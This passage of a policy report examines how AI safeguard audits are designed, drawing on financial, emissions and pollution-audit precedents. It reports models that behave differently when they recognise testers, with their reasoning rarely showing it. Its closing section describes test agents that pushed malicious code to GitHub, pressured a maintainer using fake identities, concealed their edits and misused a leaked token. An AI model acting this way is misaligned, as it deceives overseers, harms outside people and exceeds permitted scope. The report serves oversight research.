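In the second case, the company can go ahead but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This may be common while good evaluators are scarce. The company, not the evaluators, decides whether the model passes, and it tells the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' work influenced the decision.

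AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is much more exact. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. An automated evaluator decides which replies break the rules, and the system gets one of five grades. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% of replies to break the rules. The other grades compare the system with a reference made from small, openly available models. A system is graded "good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many rule-breaking replies as the reference.

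If the reference gave bad replies to 2% of prompts, for example, a system graded "good" could give them to between 1% and 3%. When MLCommons adopts a better reference, an unchanged product may lose its grade. Updating the reference keeps the grades from becoming too easy to earn, but they still depend on how other models perform, not on how much harm is tolerable. MLCommons also doesn't set a minimum grade for selling a model. The prompts are single messages covering many ordinary harms, so a good grade is weak evidence that a biology filter will stop a determined attacker. MLCommons covers attacks in a separate jailbreak benchmark.

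NIST's work is further from setting a pass mark. The second draft of its guidance on misuse, from January 2025, recommends that developers set their own limits for unacceptable risk and test whether their safeguards keep risk within those limits. A January 2026 draft from CAISI covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks.

| Standard | Who wrote it | Pass mark for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
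| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Nine experts appointed by the Commission | "Sufficiently robust"; each company sets its own risk tiers |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, whose members include AI companies | Numerical grades, but no required grade |
| NIST and CAISI drafts | A government agency | None; advice on method |

An auditor could not tell from the table whether a universal jailbreak found in the thirty-first hour is a failure. AISI's principles for safeguard evaluation do not settle that either. Standards bodies have agreed more readily on how to run a test than on what result is good enough.

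### When models outgrow a test

Numerical tests also go out of date, sometimes the first time they are used. UK AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can break into them without human help. In AISI's spring tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges that existed at the time. It completed one range in six out of ten attempts and the other in three out of ten.

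AISI then built harder ranges with the help of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a route in. It took five months to build, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it. The institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

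The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that the simulated company had no security staff watching. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, as is usual in a capability test.

Zero Energy went from impossible to easy without a stage in between, which limits its use as a measuring scale. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, so by the same calculation as for Larch's clean run, it probably succeeds at least 78% of the time. That result can't show whether the model could manage a network twice as hard, or whether the next model is better.

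The range could still work as a trigger. A standard might require stronger safeguards for any model that solves Zero Energy, and that rule would still make sense once every new model solved it. Such a rule can be written before the model exists because it takes the form "if a model can do this, its safeguards must withstand that". But the standard's writers would have to set the next trigger before models reached it, and AISI's experience suggests they might have only a few months.

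Red-teaming does not become obsolete in the same way, because the attackers improve too. Forty hours of testing with AISI's automated jailbreaking method might achieve as much as several hundred hours by hand, so a specification should also list the tools testers must have.

### When a product recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars appeared to meet a precise public standard while violating it. American regulators measured the cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds. The cars' software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and found large discrepancies, and the US Environmental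 Protection Agency accused the company of cheating on the test in September 2015.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests, but an AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Models can gather clues about where they are running. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent in a sandbox and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

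Recognising a tester matters only if the model then acts differently. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, 70 from each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models saw the user's name, email address and occupation, much as a coding assistant might. The models had to predict their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate whether they could solve a hard problem, grade a reply, and respond to requests that were only possibly harmful.

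The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale, and its refusal rate was no different. Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude gave substantive help 8.1 percentage points more often when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 13 percentage points less often when the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI. An auditor with a famous name might therefore find a model safer or less safe than the public would.

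The researchers repeated the main comparison on 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity. Confidence fell in 22, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. When they ran all 280 identities on another company's model, GLM-5.2, they found similar changes in confidence and grading, but no significant differences between individuals in how suspicious the model was. The evidence that identity affects a model's confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects caution about harmful requests. The study did not test separate filters like Larch's.

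Auditors cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal the problem. References to who the user was appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces, but in fewer than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, even though the behaviour of these newer models still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

Larch's auditor partly guarded against this by buying ordinary accounts without telling the company. To compare the two kinds of account with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 17%, the auditor would need about 370 requests on each. Detecting a rise to 11.4% would take about 7,600 on each, so an ordinary audit would probably miss small effects.

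Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior in real use, when nothing signals to it that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is strongest for rare disasters. Almost no customer asks for help with a pathogen, so an auditor who only watched ordinary traffic could wait years for a useful example. Auditors need to sample real use and also run their own tests, and they can use the ordinary traffic to make those tests look more realistic.

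### Ways to keep a standard useful

A law can require an outcome and leave the method open. The EU's "sufficiently robust" standard and the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable" standard both do this, and neither will go out of date when a new kind of jailbreak appears. Someone must then turn the outcome into a test, whether the company, as in Europe, or an IVO proposing its own benchmarks. Even an exact limit on outcomes can fail if inspectors measure them only under artificial conditions, as Volkswagen's case shows.

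Secret test items make it harder to train for the test, but the developer's servers receive every question, so the items don't stay secret. Suppose an auditor has 3,000 requests and draws 300 at random for each quarterly test. After k tests, Larch has seen 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the requests, which is about 34% after a year and 72% after three. If Larch trained its filter to stop every request it had seen, a filter that misses 3% of new harmful requests would miss only about 0.85% of those in the thirteenth test, and might seem to meet the 1% limit. The EU's code addresses this by forbidding companies to store or analyse evaluators' inputs without permission. A cautious auditor would also retire each request after one use. Neither precaution stops a model from recognising an unfamiliar question as a test.

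Expiry dates help when a standard was good enough at the time a product passed but may not remain so. A FIPS certificate lasts five years, which would be far too long for a frontier model. Larch's passes last three months at most, but short passes need fast reviews. The SafeLogic module's review has already taken six months. If every review took that long, and Larch applied for a new pass on the day it received the last one, it would hold a valid pass only half the time. The EU's code is milder, normally requiring a company to update the risk report for its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if better test methods show that the old assessment was wrong.

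The last remedy is to revise the standard. The code's drafters suggested doing this regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They already expected the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to become outdated, because it covered a handful of models when the act passed and might cover hundreds within a few years. Two years is a long time at the pace of progress AISI has measured. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in two years, and later models have exceeded that trend.

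A standard can be revised faster if it specifies how to build the test and leaves the choice of test items until later. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A standard written years ago could have included the rule "use the last three months' vulnerabilities". Larch's specification could likewise fix the topics and let the auditor write new requests each time, as it did for the retest. The new requests might be easier or harder than the old ones, so the auditor should also try both sets on the same older model and adjust for the difference.

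People will still have to update some numbers, such as the forty hours of red-teaming. NIST keeps its lists of approved encryption methods in documents separate from FIPS 140-3, so it can replace a method without revising the whole standard. A public body could likewise put the harm, the attacker and the tolerable level of risk in the main text of an AI standard, and the hours and tools in an annex that it reviews every few months. The auditor would apply whichever annex was in force when the audit began, so that neither Larch nor the public body could change the pass mark after seeing the result.

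## Whether auditors report bad news about those who pay them

A fixed pass mark does little good if the auditor leaves failures out of its report. Suppose Larch pays its auditor $1 million a year, a third of the auditor's income, and the red team finds a universal jailbreak in the thirty-first hour. If the auditor reports it, Larch may hire somebody else next year. The auditor could instead decide that the tester was too skilled for the result to count, in which case Larch would pass and hardly anyone outside would know about the jailbreak.

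Sceptics think such an audit is worse than none. Customers who might have asked Larch hard questions see a certificate and stop asking. After an accident, Larch's lawyers can tell a court that an independent expert approved the filter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a system could also miss the main causes of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most.

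The Center, a digital rights group, does not oppose outside assessment. In its companion paper, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that internal reviewers lack. It is concerned about how the rules are designed, and it cites a New York City law on hiring software as an example of bad design.

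### New York's audits of hiring software

New York passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool in the job listing.

The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

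For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. No one can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer with no published audit may have no such tool, or may have used its wide discretion to decide that the law does not cover its tool. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. That might mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results found a reason not to publish them.

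The audits that did appear were of little use to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

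New York's law failed because employers could decide that they did not need an audit. None of this shows that the auditors lied for their clients. The federal FRONTIER Act gives developers less room to decide for themselves, since whether it applies depends on their computing, revenue and spending. But a developer that can't avoid an audit may try to choose an auditor who will pass it. The best evidence on what happens then comes from factories in India.

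### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit annual audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state's safeguards resembled those that supporters of AI licensing propose. It recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

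The system still worked badly. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while properly auditing a textile mill cost about $800. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was the 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, followed new rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

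- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings agreed best with the rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit. The least accurate quarter earned about $700.

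Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked a sample of factories audited under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
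| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors who invent a reading have reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it.

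The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

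The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when it found a factory at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the factory was below one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed the behaviour of factories that had reason to fear punishment. An honest report on Larch's filter might likewise change little if there were no penalty for a weak filter.

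### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform's four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some to fail alone. If auditors were paid more but not rechecked, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business from factories unless auditors were assigned at random.

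Duflo and colleagues also offer limited evidence on two parts of the new rules, pay for accuracy and rechecks. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to what auditors reported in the old system. Auditors in the old system also seemed to report more accurately after a recheck at one of their factories. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers did not assign those changes at random.

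In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed fee. This suggests that a company can pay for an audit without gaining control over it, if it cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the price. But J-PAL does not report measuring whether the statewide version worked as well as the experiment.

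### From hundreds of factories to a handful of laboratories

In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for hundreds of factories. Six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on external testing of frontier AI.

Even in such a small market, random assignment would keep its main advantage, which is that auditors can't win business by being lenient. If three licensed auditors shared six developers equally by lottery, each would get two clients no matter how strict it was. But with a new draw every year, an auditor would have about a 70% chance of being assigned the same developer again within three years (1 − (2/3)³), so it might want to stay on good terms with that developer. And if only one of the three employed biologists, that auditor would get every audit of a biology filter without a lottery.

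An AI auditor also needs much longer to understand a client than a pollution auditor does. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year at a time when the work is complex.

Rechecks are harder to transfer to AI safeguards. Two honest red teams may get different results from the same safeguard, whereas two competent laboratories that sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers. Suppose experts find a universal jailbreak in a filter once every 240 hours on average, and two teams each work for 240 hours. Each team has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of finding nothing, so almost half the time one team will find a jailbreak and the other won't. Paying auditors for agreement would then reward luck. A recheck could still repeat the plain requests, count the false alarms and compare the alert logs, since those results should change little.

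A regulator could test the red team itself by ordering Larch to put a known flaw in the test copy of its filter without telling the auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An auditor that did not report the flaw might be incompetent or dishonest, and either would be a reason to review its licence. Larch would have to keep the secret, and its staff might prefer to warn an auditor they liked.

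In a market with few auditors, each has a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can improve audits even when the client pays, but given recent American history, they doubt that it is enough without a regulator. One study they cite compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. An AI auditor that gets a third of its income from one client also has a lot of business at stake.

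### American auditing after Enron

Financial auditing resembles AI auditing more closely than pollution testing does, because a few large firms examine complicated companies and exercise a lot of judgement. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made these changes:

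- A new non-profit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, and can investigate and fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy.
- The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.
- Auditors may no longer sell clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems.
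- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after five years.
- A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts do not.

A company's board still chooses its auditor, and the company still pays. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, argued for making companies change their audit firm regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere, including Sarbanes-Oxley, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

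It is hard to tell whether the new rules improved audits, because they applied to every American company at once, just after scandals that would have made auditors more careful anyway. Inspections allow a better comparison, because some foreign companies that sell shares in the United States have auditors in countries that kept American inspectors out. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, both of which a paying client would rather not have published. The countries that refused inspections differ in other ways too, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

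The PCAOB's inspection results are less encouraging. In 46% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on some point. Inspectors pick riskier audits more often, and insufficient evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong, but these rates are still high two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley. Brundage and colleagues also believe that financial auditing had turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, when the law had already been in force for years.

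Inspection seems worth copying for AI, but a lot of weak auditing can remain if clients still choose their auditors.

### Who could pay for AI audits

Philanthropists and developers fund most outside assessment of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for relying entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. That describes commercial testing well, but "entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also test models and FAR.AI has published results on models from four developers.

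A table in an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to having the developer pay, along with who would probably choose the auditor under each. In Gujarat, who chose the auditor may have mattered as much as who paid.

| Who pays | Who would probably choose the auditor | What could still bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | A strict auditor may lose the client |
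| All developers, through a pooled levy | Whoever runs the fund | Developers may influence the fund |
| A regulator, from a public pool | The regulator, or a lottery | Political pressure, unless a lottery decides |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |
| Businesses that use AI in sensitive work | Those businesses | They bear little of the harm to strangers |

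Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, but recommend no model yet because there is so little evidence.

A levy of 0.01% of revenue would be cheap. At Anthropic's August revenue rate, it would raise $6.5 million a year from that company alone, enough for several audits at AAL-2, the level at which an auditor can detect negligence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, because charitable funding is unpredictable and too small. The Federation's clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. A levy set by law would be safer than a voluntary fund, which developers could stop supporting after a few harsh reports.

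Insurers have the strongest interest in an accurate audit, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works well for ordinary losses but much less well for catastrophes. An insurer that has sold Larch $1 billion of cover would pay only 0.1% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, so it has little reason to fund hundreds of hours of red-teaming to prevent one. Insurers may not want the business anyway, as some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests.

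The levy with a lottery looks like the most promising option for auditing safeguards against catastrophic misuse, mainly because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Nobody has tried it on AI developers.

### Influence without a fee

Evaluators who take no money from a developer but depend on it for access have the same reason as AISI to go easy on it. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure.

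The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and Transluce, published terms for evaluators working inside companies in September 2026. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that no frontier developer own or govern an evaluation organisation or have other significant business with it. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

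In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the Forum's longer independence standard, AEF-1. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a man co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

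The example is exaggerated, but the job offer is realistic because developers and evaluators recruit the same specialists. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction. Sarbanes-Oxley imposes a one-year period on auditors who want to become senior financial managers at a client. In a profession of a few hundred people, a long ban would exclude many of those who know how to test a filter. A shorter ban, with a public record of past employers and job offers, might be a reasonable compromise. Readers of a favourable report would want to know about such ties, even though they don't prove that anyone has changed a finding.

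### What current laws and bills include

Current measures include parts of the Gujarat reform, but none includes all of it. The Illinois act, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act all let developers choose their auditors, though the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would add revocable licences and ban fees that depend on the result. California's new register of AI auditors could help the state exclude bad ones, as Gujarat's certification was meant to do before the reform.

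California's ASSURE Act goes furthest by having the state assign evaluators. If officials choose them case by case, developers can lobby those officials, which they can't do when software makes the choice, as in Gujarat.

Random rechecks would be fairly easy to add to the federal bill. It already lets the Under Secretary of Commerce order an extra assessment at any time, and Congress could require that a fixed share of those assessments be unannounced, use a different auditor, and cover developers picked at random.

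## Whether auditors can see enough, quickly and safely

An auditor sent to recheck Larch without warning could still check only what Larch let it see. More access would let the auditor check more of Larch's claims, but would also give it more secrets to protect and more work to finish before the next model came out.

### What each kind of access makes checkable

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes four levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends messages and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the model. "De facto" white-box access lets a tester run any analysis but not copy the model.

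A safeguard audit also needs access to things outside the model:

| What the auditor can use | A claim about Larch that it can then check |
|---|---|
| An ordinary customer account | The filter in public use stops plainly worded harmful requests |
| Controls for the filter and the model's refusals | The filter works even when the model would not refuse |
| Logs | Staff open every serious alert within 24 hours |
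| The model's internals | No hidden phrase switches off the model's refusals |
| Internal documents | Larch has disclosed every test it ran, including the failures |
| Staff | Nobody overruled an engineer who wanted to delay the release |

Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison fits searching for hidden phrases better than testing filters. A tester can look for a hidden phrase by measuring how strongly each part of a message affects the reply, which requires some access to the model's internals. But Tlaie and Farrell class red-teaming as a black-box method, so an auditor could learn a lot about Larch's filter without that access.

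EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent. With better software, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. An auditor can see in Larch's log that an alert waited from Friday to Monday, but an employee could explain that it waited because nobody works weekends. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

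### Protecting what auditors see

An outsider with deep access could leak a model or have it stolen. Tlaie and Farrell recommend several layers of protection:

- **On-site work** keeps the model and the documents in the developer's building.
- **Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a computer's hardware where a program can run without exposing its data to the rest of the machine.
- **Differential privacy** adds random noise to results, so that nobody can work out an individual record from them.
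- **Legal agreements** make an auditor liable for leaks.

In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work but thought it was not yet feasible. By October 2026 METR's staff were working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, so at least one developer had made on-site work possible.

Different kinds of access need different protection. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and offers a matrix for matching the type of access to its security risks. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how strict access rules become.

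Auditors also have their own confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

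### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, because although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

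The evaluators may publish their findings. Anthropic can remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but Amodei promised that the company would not remove findings for being unfavourable.

Anthropic has since made two main arrangements. The first is with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test safeguards and red-team models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, a leading supplier.

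The second arrangement is with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Under the terms EconoTimes reports, six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what belongs in them.

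In the first published result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that they cannot check most of the reasoning. Redaction should be less of a problem in an audit of a filter, because the hours of red-teaming and the number of jailbreaks reveal little that a competitor could use.

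### Whether insiders stay independent

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo described how auditors might get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and then have to criticise people who are almost their friends. He also thinks Anthropic gave up too much safety by reserving any right to redact. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

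Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission.

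These are good objections, but auditors are not independent just because they work outside the company. Gujarat's pollution auditors only visited the factories, and many still reported false readings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models.

A visiting evaluator also learns only what it thinks to ask about. An evaluator who worked at Larch would probably hear on Monday morning that nobody had opened Friday's alert. The extra information seems worth some risk of capture when checking claims about how a company behaves. The risk is harder to justify when judging whether a filter is good enough, since a separate off-site team could do that. The evaluators inside could also rotate, as American audit partners must.

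### When outside tests reached real people

In August 2026 AISI and OpenAI disclosed that models had acted against real people and systems while outside organisations were testing them. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, its simulated company networks, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. The models, working as agents, had to break into the networks and find a hidden piece of data. AISI let them use the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also disabled the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

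Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, took most of them. It tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The agent researched the people who ran the project, then used several invented identities to press one of those people to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the change.

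Two of the 19 actions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) says that in one, the model registered accounts with outside services and used a GitHub login token that another company's agent had left in public. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the setup did not work.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how the models differ because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

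AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but it concedes that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI identified several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task by the intended route. Some agents with correct instructions also went too far. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the internet. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider soon enough. It could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

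In the other incident, the security firm Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The model also found and used login details for the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations.

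Both testers then changed their methods. Irregular added safeguards to its test environment. UK AISI began building monitoring that can block an action during a test, and finer controls on internet access. It also added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and planned an outside review by METR. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping a test.

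### A security standard for auditors

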